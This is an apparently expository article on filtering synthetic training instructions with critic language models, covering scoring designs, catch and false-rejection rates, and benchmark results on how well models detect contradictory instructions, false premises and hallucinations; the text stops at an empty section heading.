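# Filtering synthetic training instructions with a critic language model: how well it catches contradictions and hallucinations

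## How a critic model filters synthetic instructions

Language models learn to follow requests from many thousands of example tasks with good answers. People once wrote most of these examples by hand, but language models now write a large share of them. An example written by a model is called a synthetic instruction. It contains a task and usually an answer, and the model that writes it is called the generator. Generators make mistakes, so developers often send their output to another model, the critic (also called an "LLM judge"), which scores each example or decides whether to keep it. Developers then use the examples the critic approves for training.

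Developers generate examples mainly because they are cheaper than human ones. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, estimate that a human preference example (a prompt with a better and a worse answer) costs about $1.30 and a synthetic one costs one to two cents. Their models made most of their gains from synthetic data within the first few hundred dollars and then levelled off. On helpfulness, human data overtook synthetic data only at a budget of $13,000, and only for two of the three models they trained; on summarization it never did. Because the gains level off long before the budget is spent, Banerjee and colleagues suspect that they are limited by the quality of the synthetic data. If so, improving the data would help more than adding to it, and filtering is one way to improve it.

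Besides cost, *Know When To Fold 'Em* (2026), which proposes a cheaper way to generate problems with solutions, cites privacy constraints and the need for domain experts as obstacles to collecting human data. Human data also has faults. A textbook chapter from the publisher Manning describes human preference labels as noisy but not very biased, and synthetic ones as the reverse. This difference matters for filtering because random errors partly cancel out over a large dataset, while a generator's systematic errors recur.

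### Self-Instruct and its hand-written rules

Most later work builds on the recipe that Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) describe in *Self-Instruct*. They started with a pool of 175 tasks that they and their labmates had written. At each step, a program drew eight tasks from the pool, six written by humans and two by GPT-3, and showed them to GPT-3 as examples for writing new ones. GPT-3 then labeled each new task as classification or not, and wrote inputs and outputs for it. The process produced 52,445 instructions and 82,439 worked instances of them.

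The filter used rules that a program can apply without understanding the text, rather than a critic model. It dropped new instructions whose wording overlapped too heavily with an existing one, or that mentioned images, pictures or graphs, which a text model could not handle. It also dropped instructions of extreme length and outputs that merely repeated the input. One rule addressed contradiction by removing instances that had the same input but different outputs.

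One of the researchers then read 200 of the examples that passed the rules and judged that the instruction described a valid task in 92% of them, but the output was correct and acceptable in only 58%. All parts were valid in 54%. Not all of the flaws were contradictions or hallucinations, since some inputs did not suit their task. Training on the data still improved GPT-3 greatly, and Wang and colleagues argued that a partly correct example can give useful guidance. Rules of this sort could not have filtered much better, because a false answer can have the right length and format, and rejecting it requires reading it.

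### One example from generation to verdict

Suppose a developer wants a model that can answer questions about local history and has this invented passage: "The Harrow Street baths opened in 1908. The city closed them in 1991 and reopened the building as a library in 1996." A program sends the passage to the generator and requests one question with its answer. The generator returns the question "What is the old Harrow Street baths building now?" and the answer "It has been a library since 1996." The program saves both, and a careful developer has it save the source passage too.

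Rules that need little compute usually run next. In *LegalOne* (2026), a family of models for legal reasoning, these rules remove truncated responses, duplicates and text that mixes Chinese and English too much. Only the remaining examples go to the critic, which needs more compute. The program fills a template with each example and the grading criteria and sends it to the critic. The critic replies with a score or a verdict in a fixed format, often with a short explanation. The format lets the program add the example to the training file or discard it without human review.

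Some developers start filtering before an example is fully generated. The method in *Know When To Fold 'Em* checks the problem first, then the solution at intermediate stages, and stops generation as soon as a check fails, because every further word costs money.

The critic's judgments depend heavily on what its template contains. For a German law dataset, *Domain-Adaptation through Synthetic Data* (2026) describes a reviewer model with access only to the statute text behind each question. The reviewer could remove pairs but not add or change them, and it kept 23,905 of 31,777. A critic that gets no source passage has to judge facts from what it learned in training, which would include nothing about the Harrow Street baths.

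The simplest setup uses one model both to generate instructions and to critique them. But a critic may excuse errors in its own output more often than the same kind of error in another model's output, a tendency researchers call self-preference. *CuratorKIT* (2026), a ready-made tool for generating and filtering synthetic training data, has a separate setting for the judge model to avoid this leniency, according to a comment in its sample code.

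### Four kinds of flaw

Instructions based on the Harrow Street passage can have all the flaws that a filter should catch here. An instruction may contain conflicting requirements: "Summarise the passage in exactly one sentence, and give each of the three dates a sentence of its own." No model can satisfy both. Real cases tend to be less obvious. The filter prompt in *CCTU* (2026), a benchmark for tool use, gives the example of an instruction that requires JSON, a structured data format, and also a full stop outside the JSON. The prompt also covers conflicts between an instruction and its context, such as a limit of one tool call on a task that needs two different tools. A critic can detect the tool conflict only if the template describes the tools.

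An instruction can also rest on a false premise. The question "Why did the city demolish the Harrow Street baths in 1991?" is internally consistent even if the city never demolished them. A critic can catch the error only by checking the question against the passage or against other information about the building. Any answer that gives a reason for the demolition repeats the error and has to make up the reason.

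An answer can also contradict its instruction or its source. Suppose a passage gives 1908 as the year some baths opened, and the request is "In which year did the baths open? Reply with the year only." The answer "1918" contradicts the passage, but a filter that checks only format would pass it. The answer "They opened in 1908" agrees with the passage but disobeys the request, and a filter that only compares answers with sources would pass it.

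Finally, an answer can contain an invented fact: "The baths opened in 1908, to a design by the architect Edwin Marsh." The passage names no architect, but nothing in it contradicts this answer, so a search for contradictions would miss the invention. Catching it requires a separate check for claims the passage doesn't support.

Researchers classify conflicting requirements and contradictory answers as contradictions, meaning that two parts of the example cannot both hold or that the example conflicts with its source passage. They classify false premises and invented facts as hallucinations, meaning content stated as fact that is false or that the source passage does not support. Some errors, such as "1918", are both. The architect might be real, in which case the answer is true but still unsupported. Whether that counts as a flaw depends on whether the developer wants the model to draw on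 its own knowledge or use only the text it is given.

Published filter prompts differ in how much of this they cover. The prompt in *RLAR* (2026), a reinforcement learning system, lists faults in the query (such as ambiguous or misleading wording) separately from faults in the response (such as wrong answers or made-up facts), and an example fails if either is substandard. Many others cover only the response.

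### Scores, checklists and claim checks

The simplest critic gives each example one overall score. The prompt sets a scale and a quality to rate, and the program keeps every example that scores at or above a threshold. *AlpaGasus* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) used a scale of 0 to 5 and a threshold of 4.5. The critic can be small. *FineInstructions* (2026), which turns pre-training text into instructions on a very large scale, uses a judge model with 3.8 billion parameters to rate each pair from 1 to 5 and keeps those that score 4 or more.

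An overall score can reflect any of the four flaws, because the critic sees the whole example, but a single flaw may lower the score only slightly. *DKL* (2026), on teaching new knowledge to already trained models, describes a single rating from 1 to 10 for accuracy, relevance, clarity and usefulness together. The answer with the invented architect is relevant, clear and right about the date. If the critic finds the architect doubtful, it might take off one point, and a filter with a threshold of 8 would still keep the example. The *DKL* filter keeps only examples rated 10, so it would remove this one, but it would also remove a sound example that lost a point for slightly clumsy wording.

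Scoring different qualities separately helps somewhat. The critic in *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) rates accuracy, fluency, detail, relevance and overall quality, each on a five-point scale. In *LegalOne*, two of the scores directly concern contradiction. One covers whether the reasoning keeps a stable position, and the other covers whether the final answer follows from that reasoning.

A checklist replaces the rating scale with yes-or-no questions. *Prosa* (2026), a benchmark built from Brazilian Portuguese chats, argues that a verdict on one criterion is simpler to obtain than an overall score, which is hard to reproduce and hides the reasons behind it because the judge must combine many considerations into one number. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) uses four questions to check test items made from a knowledge base: is the wording natural, does each name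 have a single meaning, are the entities well known, and are all the facts true? An item stays only if it passes all four.

A critic that checks each criterion separately also records why it rejected a sample. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) reports on a judge that checked 4,413 synthetic runs of AI agents and passed 2,871 on every criterion. The failures included 895 incorrect or incomplete deliverables and 129 violations of protected files. Developers can use these counts to decide what to fix, which they couldn't do with only an average score.

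The questions can also be specific to the example. In *IF-CRITIC*, Wen, Niu and colleagues (2025) had one model break each instruction into its separate requirements and another score the answer 0 or 1 on each. This suits answers that disobey their instructions. It should also expose conflicting requirements indirectly, because if an instruction demands both one sentence and three, any answer fails at least one requirement. But the failure is recorded against the answer, not the instruction, so a pipeline that reacts by requesting a new answer will keep requesting them. It's better to ask the critic directly whether the requirements conflict, before any answer exists. The *CCTU* prompt does this, and has the critic explain its reasoning before it concludes. In *ImpRIF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) similarly had a model check candidate instructions for logical soundness, in a dataset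 where each instruction combines several hidden requirements.

The longer the checklist, the more sound examples the critic wrongly rejects. If it wrongly fails 5% of sound examples on each question, and the errors are independent, it rejects about 19% of them with four questions and about 40% with ten. A checklist also doesn't catch flaws that none of its questions cover.

Claim checking is narrower and, for hallucination, more thorough. A model splits the answer into single statements. For example, "The baths opened in 1908, to a design by the architect Edwin Marsh" becomes "The baths opened in 1908" and "Edwin Marsh designed the baths." The critic then compares each statement with the source passage and marks it as supported or not, so it can flag an invented architect even when the date is correct. The program combines the marks into a score. Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues (2026)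 tested a filter of this type that keeps each source passage on record, in *Provenance-Grounded Gating and Adaptive Recovery in Synthetic Post-Training Data Curation*.

A threshold can still let invented facts through. If the score is the share of statements that are supported, a cutoff of 0.8 passes an answer with ten statements, one of them invented. An invented fact therefore survives more easily in a long answer, unless the filter requires support for every statement.

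The method also judges answers only against the passage, so it accepts an answer that repeats an error in the passage and rejects one that adds a true fact from general knowledge. It usually doesn't check the instruction, because the claims it tests come from the answer. For example, "Why did the city demolish the baths?" assumes that the city demolished them, but only a pipeline that extracts the assumptions behind questions would test this.

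### Filters that sample new answers

Other designs give a model the instruction several times and examine its responses, instead of having a model read the stored example for errors.

For tasks with a short final answer, such as a number or a choice from A to D, the program can collect, say, 16 fresh answers and reject the example if the most common one differs from the stored answer. Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) filtered reasoning problems this way in *CoT-Self-Instruct*. They argue that a match between the fresh and stored answers is stronger evidence than agreement among the fresh answers alone, because the generator wrote the stored answer while constructing the problem, with all the intermediate steps at hand, whereas the fresh answers come from only the question.

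The vote can expose a wrong stored answer even when nobody knows the right one. It may also expose conflicting requirements, if they make the fresh answers vary widely. But if the model usually makes a certain mistake, it will make it in most of the 16 answers too, and the vote will then confirm a wrong stored answer or reject a right one. When the model solves a sound but hard problem only one time in four, the majority may well be wrong, and the filter then removes an example the trained model could have learned from. Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues accept this and describe the rejected examples as either wrongly labelled or too difficult. Because the vote covers only the final answer, it also misses invented details in the reasoning that leads to a correct number.

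Open-ended tasks have no single answer to vote on, so the program can instead use a reward model, which is trained to predict how highly people would rate an answer. In *R.I.P*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) reasoned that when an instruction is unclear or contains conflicting information, the model answering it has to guess, so some answers are bad and the gap between the best and worst is wide. Their method, RIP, samples up to 64 answers per instruction and keeps the instruction only if the worst answer scores high enough and is long enough, and the score gap between the best and worst answers is small enough. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) later used RIP with a minimum score of −1, a minimum length of 1,878 and a maximum gap of 1.

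The lowest score can reveal a conflicting instruction more clearly than the average. For example, four answers to a clear instruction might score 7, 8, 7 and 8, while four answers to a conflicting one score 8, 8, 7 and 2, because the model usually finds a tolerable compromise but fails once. The averages are fairly close, at 7.5 and 6.25, but the minimums are 7 and 2. *CoT-Self-Instruct* uses the lowest score for its open-ended tasks, but it picks the best instruction from each batch instead of applying a single threshold to all topics, which had shifted the mix of topics.

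A low minimum score can have several causes, including an instruction that is difficult but sound, or one that the reward model rates oddly. An instruction with a false premise may still get high scores, for example if every sampled answer smoothly explains the demolition of the baths and the reward model lacks the information that the building still stands. This design also doesn't check the facts in a stored answer, because it rates the instruction using other answers.

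### Several critics

A developer who distrusts one critic can use several, but the results depend more on the rule for combining their verdicts than on the added critics. Suppose three critics err independently, and each catches 60% of flawed examples and wrongly rejects 10% of sound ones. If an example is rejected when any critic objects, the panel catches 94% of the flawed examples and rejects 27% of the sound ones. If rejection takes a majority, the panel catches 65% of the flawed examples and rejects about 3% of the sound ones.

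Vetoes also remove a lot of data in practice. *Learning What to Fail On* (2026) filtered generated examples for a text-inference task, keeping only those that every critic on a panel approved. One critic left 16,147 examples, two left 9,312, and three left 6,438, but we can't tell from these counts how many of the removed examples were bad. Wen and colleagues let two extra models veto the critiques they collected for training their critic, which removed 11.3% of them. *CUA-Gym* (2026), which builds tasks for agents that operate computers, instead uses a majority vote among critics from different model families.

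*BARRED* (2026) adds an advocate, a model that argues before the panel of judges that an example's label is correct. The examples are labelled texts for training models that enforce an organisation's rules. The advocate never changes its position over several rounds, and the example is valid only if at some point all the judges accept the label. If the advocate cannot persuade them all, the example is probably inconsistent. Unanimous acceptance seems to be weaker evidence that the label is right, since a skilled advocate may also persuade the judges to accept a wrong one.

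All this assumes that the critics make different mistakes, but their mistakes mostly overlap. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models labelled the same 1,000 items. All nine were wrong on 51 of them, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item on average. This overlap is usually expressed as the effective number of votes, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, it is 2.2. False alarms of "contradiction" made up 51% of the confusions in which all nine judges were wrong, so a panel can unanimously reject a sound example for a conflict that isn't there.

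Combining votes from different models and prompts helps a little. In *SynthAVE* (2026), on labels for product data, 21 combinations of model and prompt were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so adding a model from another family helps more than adding a new prompt. Asking the same critic again helps least. Banerjee and colleagues had a judge vote 32 times on each pair, and on average 88 to 92% of its votes agreed with its own majority. This shows that the judge was consistent, but they note that it doesn't show whether the judge was correct.

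### Repair instead of rejection

Many rejected examples have only one flaw, and generating them has already cost money, so some pipelines send the critic's feedback to the generator for repair. In *CUA-Gym*, the reviewing model writes a report on what failed, and the generator revises its scripts using only that report, for at most five rounds. Bhattacharjee and colleagues choose the repair by the type of failure. If an answer has very little support in its source passage, the program first tries a stricter prompt that confines the generator to the passage. If the support is moderate, it treats the failure as chance and tries again with different amounts of randomness in the sampling. As a last resort, the generator writes a new instruction.

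Most of the tasks that still failed in *CUA-Gym* after five rounds had ambiguous instructions or impossible specifications, which revising the scripts could not fix. Similarly, rewriting an answer does not remove a conflict or a false premise from the question.

Repair also gives the critic several chances to miss a flaw. If a critic misses 20% of flawed versions, and its misses are independent from round to round, an example whose flaw survives every revision has a 67% chance of passing at least one of five rounds. Actual misses probably cluster on the same examples, which brings the figure down towards 20%. Still, resubmitting examples to the same critic favours the flaws it tends to overlook, so a final check by a different model would be a reasonable precaution.

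### Tasks that a program can run

For some tasks, such as writing code, developers can use tests instead of a model's judgment. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), which covers agents that work in a command line, describes an experiment with keeping only the runs that pass their tests, where tests exist. Yang and colleagues attach verification code to each requirement in their instructions. Programs can also help within a critic-based filter. Because language models are unreliable at counting, Wen and colleagues used scripts to measure the length of the relevant text and had the judge revise its critique accordingly.

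Fluent prose does not affect checks that run tests, but these checks catch only the errors the tests cover, and a model often wrote the tests. They also cannot detect a false premise in an essay question, such as a demolition that never happened.

The table shows which of the four flaws each design could detect if its model were perfect. Panels and repair loops have no separate rows because they can detect the same flaws as the check they repeat.

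| Design | Conflicting requirements | False premise | Answer contradicts instruction or source | Invented fact in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One overall score | Yes, if the rating covers the instruction | Yes, with the passage or the right knowledge | Yes | Yes, with the passage or the right knowledge |
| Yes-or-no checklist | If a question covers it | If a question covers it | Yes | If a question covers it |
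| Claims against the source passage | No | Only if the program also extracts claims from the instruction | Source yes, instruction no | Yes |
| Majority of sampled answers | Indirectly, if answers scatter | Rarely | Yes, in the final answer | Only in the final answer |
| Lowest reward score | Indirectly | Indirectly, if some answers suffer | No | No |
| Running the task | If no output can pass | No | Yes, for whatever the tests cover | Rarely |

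### How to measure a filter

Two rates describe how well a critic filters examples. The catch rate, R, is the share of flawed examples it rejects (most papers call this recall, with "flawed" as the positive class). The false rejection rate, F, is the share of sound examples it rejects. Judging a critic requires both rates, since a critic that rejects everything has a perfect catch rate.

What the developer ends up with depends also on the initial flaw rate, p. Out of all examples, a share p(1 − R) is flawed and gets through, and a share (1 − p)(1 − F) is sound and gets through. The residual flaw rate is the flawed part of what remains:

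residual flaw rate = p(1 − R) / [p(1 − R) + (1 − p)(1 − F)]

We can compare a good critic with a weak one on 10,000 examples, with p = 20% and F = 10%. Of these, 2,000 are flawed and 8,000 are sound.

| | R = 80% | R = 35% |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed examples rejected | 1,600 | 700 |
| Flawed examples kept | 400 | 1,300 |
| Sound examples rejected | 800 | 800 |
| Sound examples kept | 7,200 | 7,200 |
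| Residual flaw rate | 5.3% | 15.3% |
| Sound share of the rejected examples | 33% | 53% |

The good critic cuts the flaw rate to about a quarter of its original level, but a third of the examples it discards are sound. The weak critic discards 1,500 examples, more than half of them sound, and lowers the flaw rate only from 20% to 15.3%. If a critic rejects flawed and sound examples at the same rate (R = F), filtering shrinks the dataset without changing the flaw rate.

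Precision is the share of rejected examples that are in fact flawed, which is 67% for the good critic and 47% for the weak one. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and catch rate, so it is low if either is low. It is 0.73 for the good critic and 0.40 for the weak one. Both measures depend on the initial flaw rate as well as on the critic. In a cleaner dataset, with p = 2%, the good critic rejects 160 flawed examples and 980 sound ones, so its precision drops to 14%. An F1 score from a test in which half the items are flawed is therefore a poor guide to performance on a dataset in which 2% are, and R and F are more useful for that purpose.

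Developers more often publish how many examples survived, which is weak evidence of how well the critic detects flaws. The good critic above rejects 24% of the examples, close to the 25% that the German law reviewer rejected. But if the initial flaw rate is 30%, a critic with R = 40% and F = 17% also rejects 24%, and 23.7% of what remains is flawed. Agreement between two critics doesn't establish accuracy either. In *From Procedures to Permissions*, the judge agreed with a second model, GPT-6 Sol, on 91 of 100 sampled runs. This suggests that the choice between those two models mattered little, but it doesn't show how many flawed runs both of them passed.

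Measuring a filter's catch rate, the share of flawed examples it removes, requires examples with known flaws. In *DKL*, the filter removed about 71% of the question-and-answer pairs that people had marked as ill-formed. A random sample has to be large because only its flawed examples count toward the catch rate. If 20% of examples are flawed, a sample of 100 contains only about 20 flawed ones, and a catch rate of 80% measured on 20 examples has a margin of error of about ±18 percentage points.

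## Tests of whether models notice contradictory instructions

A critic can reject an instruction for conflicting requirements only if it detects the conflict. *ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) directly tests whether language models detect such conflicts.

### Conflicts added to sound instructions

He and colleagues wrote 100 short requests for tasks such as emails, plans, stories and reviews. GPT-4o expanded each request with six types of constraint (content, keywords, phrases, length, format and style), bringing the average length to 139 words. GPT-4o then wrote further requirements that each contradicted an existing one. Some conflicts involve one type of constraint, such as "exactly five paragraphs" and "at most four". Others involve two, such as a ban on the word "unforgettable" in a text that has to open with "Embark on an unforgettable journey". Two annotators corrected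 the results and a third reviewed them. Adding the conflicting requirements one at a time to the end of an instruction produced 864 contradictory versions for comparison with the 100 consistent originals.

The models had to judge whether each instruction contained constraints that cannot be satisfied together, explaining before they answered yes or no. A model filtering a dataset would have much the same task. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest average F1, 91.5%, ahead of Claude 4.5 Sonnet at 87.3% and GPT-4o at 84.9%. Small open models did far worse. Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters, for example, scored 32.9%. About half the items in each comparison were contradictory, so a model that always answered "yes" would score about 66%, only slightly below Gemini 1.5 Flash's 67.1%.

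Most of the strong models did worse on conflicts across types than on conflicts within one type. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 92.7% within one type and 74.6% across types. Two conflicting paragraph counts are easier to notice than a banned word inside a required phrase. The gap was smaller for DeepSeek-R1 (92.7% against 89.2%) and almost gone for Claude 4.5 Sonnet (87.7% against 86.3%).

F1 doesn't show whether a model misses conflicts or raises false alarms, but we can work out the counts from the published scores. Every comparison reuses the same 100 sound instructions, so a model's number of false alarms has to fit all nine of its scores. Claude 4.5 Sonnet raised 26 false alarms and caught about 99% of the conflicts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised 9 and caught 86%, so the newer model was more likely to flag an instruction, but not clearly better at telling contradictory instructions from sound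 ones. Some of the newer model's false alarms may be real conflicts that the annotators overlooked.

### Silence when answering

He and colleagues gave models the contradictory instructions as ordinary requests, without asking whether they conflicted. GPT-4o answered 97.5% of those with one or two conflicts without comment, meeting some requirements and dropping others. Claude 4.5 Sonnet mentioned the conflict most often, but in only 45% of cases. It asked the user to clarify in 36% and chose a resolution and said so in 9%. Models also tended to follow the later of two conflicting requirements. A generator will therefore usually write a normal-looking answer to a contradictory instruction, and a critic that judges only the answer will have little evidence of the contradiction.

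In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap when one prompt assigned two opposing roles with equal authority, such as a buyer's and a seller's. Five small and mid-size models acknowledged the incompatibility in 72% of direct checks. While carrying out tasks, they stated it openly in 22% of responses, hinted at some tension in 36% and gave no sign of it in 42%. This is weaker evidence than ConInstruct's because some of the paired roles, such as "helpful" and "cautious", don't strictly exclude each other, so it may be reasonable not to mention a conflict between them.

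More capable models can state a flaw and still return the wrong verdict. For *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, Yang and Wang (2026) wrote 30 pairs of mechanics problems. One problem in each pair was valid, and the other had a changed value or assumption that made the situation physically impossible. For example, a gauge reading might put the end of a beam below its resting level when the loads must lift it. Each reply had to give the status "solved" or "cannot solve", and the prompt did not warn that a problem might be flawed. GPT-6-Astra, GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 rejected all 30 impossible problems, while Claude Opus 4.8 rejected 7 and Claude Sonnet 5 only 3.

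Three other recent models (Claude Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5) missed 12 impossible problems between them. In 11 of those replies, the model stated the flaw, solved a corrected version of the problem and reported the original as "solved". A filter that reads only the status would miss the correction, though a person reading the whole reply would see it.

Changing the status options largely fixed this. In a retest of four Claude models, Yang and Wang replaced "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked for the type of defect and a reason. Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 then rejected all 30 impossible problems, up from 12 and 9 respectively. With the new options, no model wrongly rejected more than three valid problems, although three of the four solved fewer of them correctly. That loss matters little for a critic, which doesn't have to solve the problems. A critic's verdict options should therefore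 include one for flawed instructions.

The retest also showed that a single measurement can be unreliable. Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 of the impossible problems in three runs, then 12 in a later run with the same prompt. Yang and Wang could not tell whether the provider had changed the model or whether its results vary that much anyway.

### The cost of vigilance

He and colleagues also tried a prompt that tells the model to look for conflicts first, then carry out the instruction if there are none or ask for clarification if there are. With this prompt, GPT-4o flagged 96% of the instructions with one conflict, but also 40% of those with none. GPT-4o mini flagged 96% and 53%, respectively, and Claude 3.5 Haiku flagged 84% and 22%.

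At these rates, GPT-4o would discard many sound instructions from a dataset with few contradictions. If 5% of 10,000 instructions were contradictory, it would remove 480 of the 500 contradictory ones and 3,800 of the 9,500 sound ones, so only about 11% of what it removed would be contradictory.

However, that prompt was written for a conversational assistant, where an unnecessary question takes only a few seconds of the user's time, and not for a dataset filter. The plain yes-or-no question is closer to a filter. Its F1 scores imply that GPT-4o flagged 13% of the sound instructions instead of 40%, though its catch rate also fell, to 85%. The table applies the rates from both prompts to the same 10,000 instructions.

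| Model and prompt | Catch rate | False rejection rate | Contradictory removed, of 500 | Sound removed, of 9,500 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, told to ask for clarification | 96% | 40% | 480 | 3,800 | 11% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet, yes or no | 99% | 26% | 495 | 2,470 | 17% |
| GPT-4o, yes or no | 85% | 13% | 425 | 1,235 | 26% |
| DeepSeek-R1, yes or no | 92% | 8% | 460 | 760 | 38% |

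Even DeepSeek-R1 would discard more sound instructions than contradictory ones. A developer who can easily generate replacements might accept this, since the contradictory share of the remaining data would fall from 5% to about 0.5%. The false rejection rates may also be lower on ordinary datasets. Every sound instruction in ConInstruct contains all six types of constraint, and models probably reject shorter, simpler instructions by mistake less often.

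Another way to limit false alarms is to define conflict narrowly. The judge prompt in *SEIF* (2026), a reinforcement learning method for instruction following, counts only provable contradictions as conflicts. Tight word limits and difficult or badly written requests don't count, and an instruction passes if at least one possible output would satisfy it. This should keep demanding but sound instructions from being rejected, but it will also let through conflicts that depend on interpretation.

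### Less obvious conflicts

ConInstruct leaves out conflicts that depend on interpretation. Its annotators had to make every conflict indisputable and revised the ambiguous ones. For example, a limit of 150 to 200 words did not count as conflicting with a demand that the email be "brief", because "brief" has no fixed length. The test therefore lacks the cases that a critic is most likely to judge inconsistently. The added requirement also always came at the end and directly contradicted something earlier in the text. A generator's accidental contradictions are unlikely to follow this pattern, so the catch rates in the table are probably higher than a filter would achieve on real data.

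Tests with subtler conflicts support this. *Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human-LLM Dialogue* (Wang, Zhu and Ning, 2026) tested sixteen models on conversations in which a later message conflicts with an earlier one without openly revising it. In one, the user asks for a trip with his wife and children and later adds a wine-pairing dinner and a late-night jazz show. The models had to classify each new message as compatible, an explicit revision or an implicit conflict. On average they caught 25% of the implicit conflicts, with Kimi K2.6 catching 53%, Claude Opus 4.8 40% and GPT-5.5 12%. They often mistook the conflicts they missed for normal conversation. When the models answered the message instead of classifying it, they recognised the conflict about 20% of the time.

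Part of this failure may come from what the annotators counted as incompatible. The parents could hire a babysitter, so a model that calls the jazz show compatible isn't clearly wrong. But a developer who filters synthetic conversations has to make the same judgment, and can't expect the critic to judge as people would unless the prompt explains how.

Three requirements can conflict even when any two of them can be met together. *SEIF*'s prompt asks for at least one pair of mutually exclusive constraints, so a critic that took it literally would pass a three-way conflict of this kind. *VCIFBench* (2026), a benchmark of instructions about videos, includes 100 contradictory instructions, 30 of them with three-way conflicts. Only 5.9% of the models' responses showed any awareness of the conflict, and 60.5% met a convenient subset of the requirements and ignored or broke the rest. Nobody had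 asked the models to look for conflicts, so the result measures how rarely they mention one unprompted. A critic asked directly would presumably do better.

Conflicting instructions can be valid if the prompt specifies which one takes priority. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, gave models instructions with up to 12 ranked levels and the rule that the higher rank prevails. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, met every prevailing requirement in 42.7% of tasks. The benchmark measures whether models resolve conflicts correctly, so a model could notice every conflict and still fail. A critic that rejects all conflicting instructions would also discard examples that teach a model to follow priorities.

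### Contradictions inside longer text

Two statements far apart in an answer or a source passage can also contradict each other. Mündler, He and colleagues did early work on this with ChatGPT in *Self-Contradictory Hallucinations of LLMs* (2023). They took a sentence from a description ChatGPT had written, such as one giving a researcher's date of birth, and had ChatGPT write it again from the preceding text with the date left blank. A model then compared the two versions and gave an explanation before answering yes or no on whether they contradicted each other. ChatGPT contradicted itself on 17.7% of its sentences, and this detector reached an F1 of about 80%.

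Two contradictory sentences can't both be true, so this comparison exposes false statements without a source passage. It misses falsehoods that the model repeats consistently. The 17.7% figure also includes contradictions between a sentence and its rewritten version, so it doesn't measure how often a finished text contradicts itself. The detector's task was also easier than that of a critic reading a whole example, because the detector received the two claims side by side and the critic has to find them first.

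Gokul, Tenneti and Nakkiran (2025), in *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems*, tested this harder task on sets of documents like those a search step passes to a language model. They had Claude 3 Sonnet plant contradictions, then asked four models whether each set contained any. Claude 3 Sonnet, prompted to reason step by step, did best, catching 57% of the contradictory sets and wrongly flagging about 5% of the clean ones. This is a much more cautious pattern than in ConInstruct. The step-by-step prompt helped Claude 3 Sonnet but cut the catch rate of Llama 3.3 70B from 54% to 20%.

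The models found contradictions between two documents most easily, with Llama 3.3 70B catching 89% of them. No model caught more than 46% of the contradictions within a single document. This is a problem for filters, because checking a long synthetic answer means finding contradictions within a single document.

Gokul and colleagues also planted conditional contradictions, in which a third document makes two others incompatible. One document might say that the Smiths always holiday in the tropics in winter, another that they ski every winter, and a third that they take only one holiday a year. Human annotators saw a conflict in only 17 of 40 such cases, compared with 84 of 100 simpler ones. Gokul and colleagues take this as evidence that the contradictions are subtle, but it could equally mean that the generator often failed to produce one. They rechecked the 16 simpler cases that the annotators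 had missed and confirmed a contradiction in each, but report no such check for the conditional ones. One of their published examples gives the same text for the first two documents, so those two can't conflict. A model's catch rate on these cases may therefore partly measure agreement with wrong labels.

Newer models still miss many contradictions in running text. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,646 items, some of them documents with inserted contradictions and others step-by-step reasoning that people had checked for contradictions. GPT-6-Sol's balanced accuracy, the average of its catch rate and the share of sound items it passed, was 77%, where guessing gives 50%. It had to answer without an explanation, which may have held it back. The paper also tested decision models, which return only a verdict and a probability.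 The best of these reached 73% at less than a hundredth of the cost.

One decision model, *jev*, missed 49% of the contradictions in documents and 81% of those in reasoning. But when asked to find answers that broke an explicit instruction, it wrongly flagged 56% of the answers that had followed their instructions. A developer who tests a critic on one kind of contradiction therefore can't assume it will be equally strict or lenient on another.

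### False and missing premises

Models often answer questions with false premises as if the premises were true. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested a language model that runs on users' own devices. The model invented answers to 69.1% of 110 false-premise questions, but refused only 0.7% of 150 answerable ones. A comparable Gemma model invented answers about 26% of the time, so the rate varies a lot even among small models.

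Telling a model to check premises can make it object to most questions, including sound ones. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) tested models on real questions from a Reddit forum, annotated for false assumptions. When simply asked to answer, Llama 3.1 8B openly challenged none of the false premises. When also told to point out false assumptions, it challenged 74% of them and 57% of the sound questions. Qwen2.5 7B challenged 76% of the false premises and 78% of the sound questions, so using it as a filter would shrink the dataset without reducing the share of questions with false premises.

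The models held more information about the premises than their answers showed. Wagner trained a simple classifier (a probe) on Llama's internal activations and used the premise-checking prompt only on questions the probe flagged. Llama then challenged 42% of the false premises and 14% of the sound questions. This method requires access to the model's internals. The models were small and were tested on 120 questions of each kind. Larger models store more facts and may well be better at telling false premises from sound ones.

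*Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) collected 274 mathematical, logical and everyday word problems from which a pipeline had removed or altered necessary information. Several models did better when a number was missing than when a condition or qualifying phrase had changed, and no model did well on all six kinds of change.

A model can fail to notice that a problem lacks necessary information when the question makes that information up. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) describes a problem that asks for a total in dollars without giving a price. When the question added only that Jones was born in Ohio, the model replied that the total could not be determined. When the question added "Given that Jones sells each of them for $3", the model multiplied 14 by $3 and answered $42. That answer is defensible, because a reader could take "given that" as permission to assume the price.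 But on questions about a passage, models sometimes attributed the invented premise to the passage itself. A critic asked only whether a question contains enough information to answer would probably pass such an example, so the filter prompt also has to tell the critic to check whether the source passage supports what the question assumes.

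## Tests of whether models notice hallucinations

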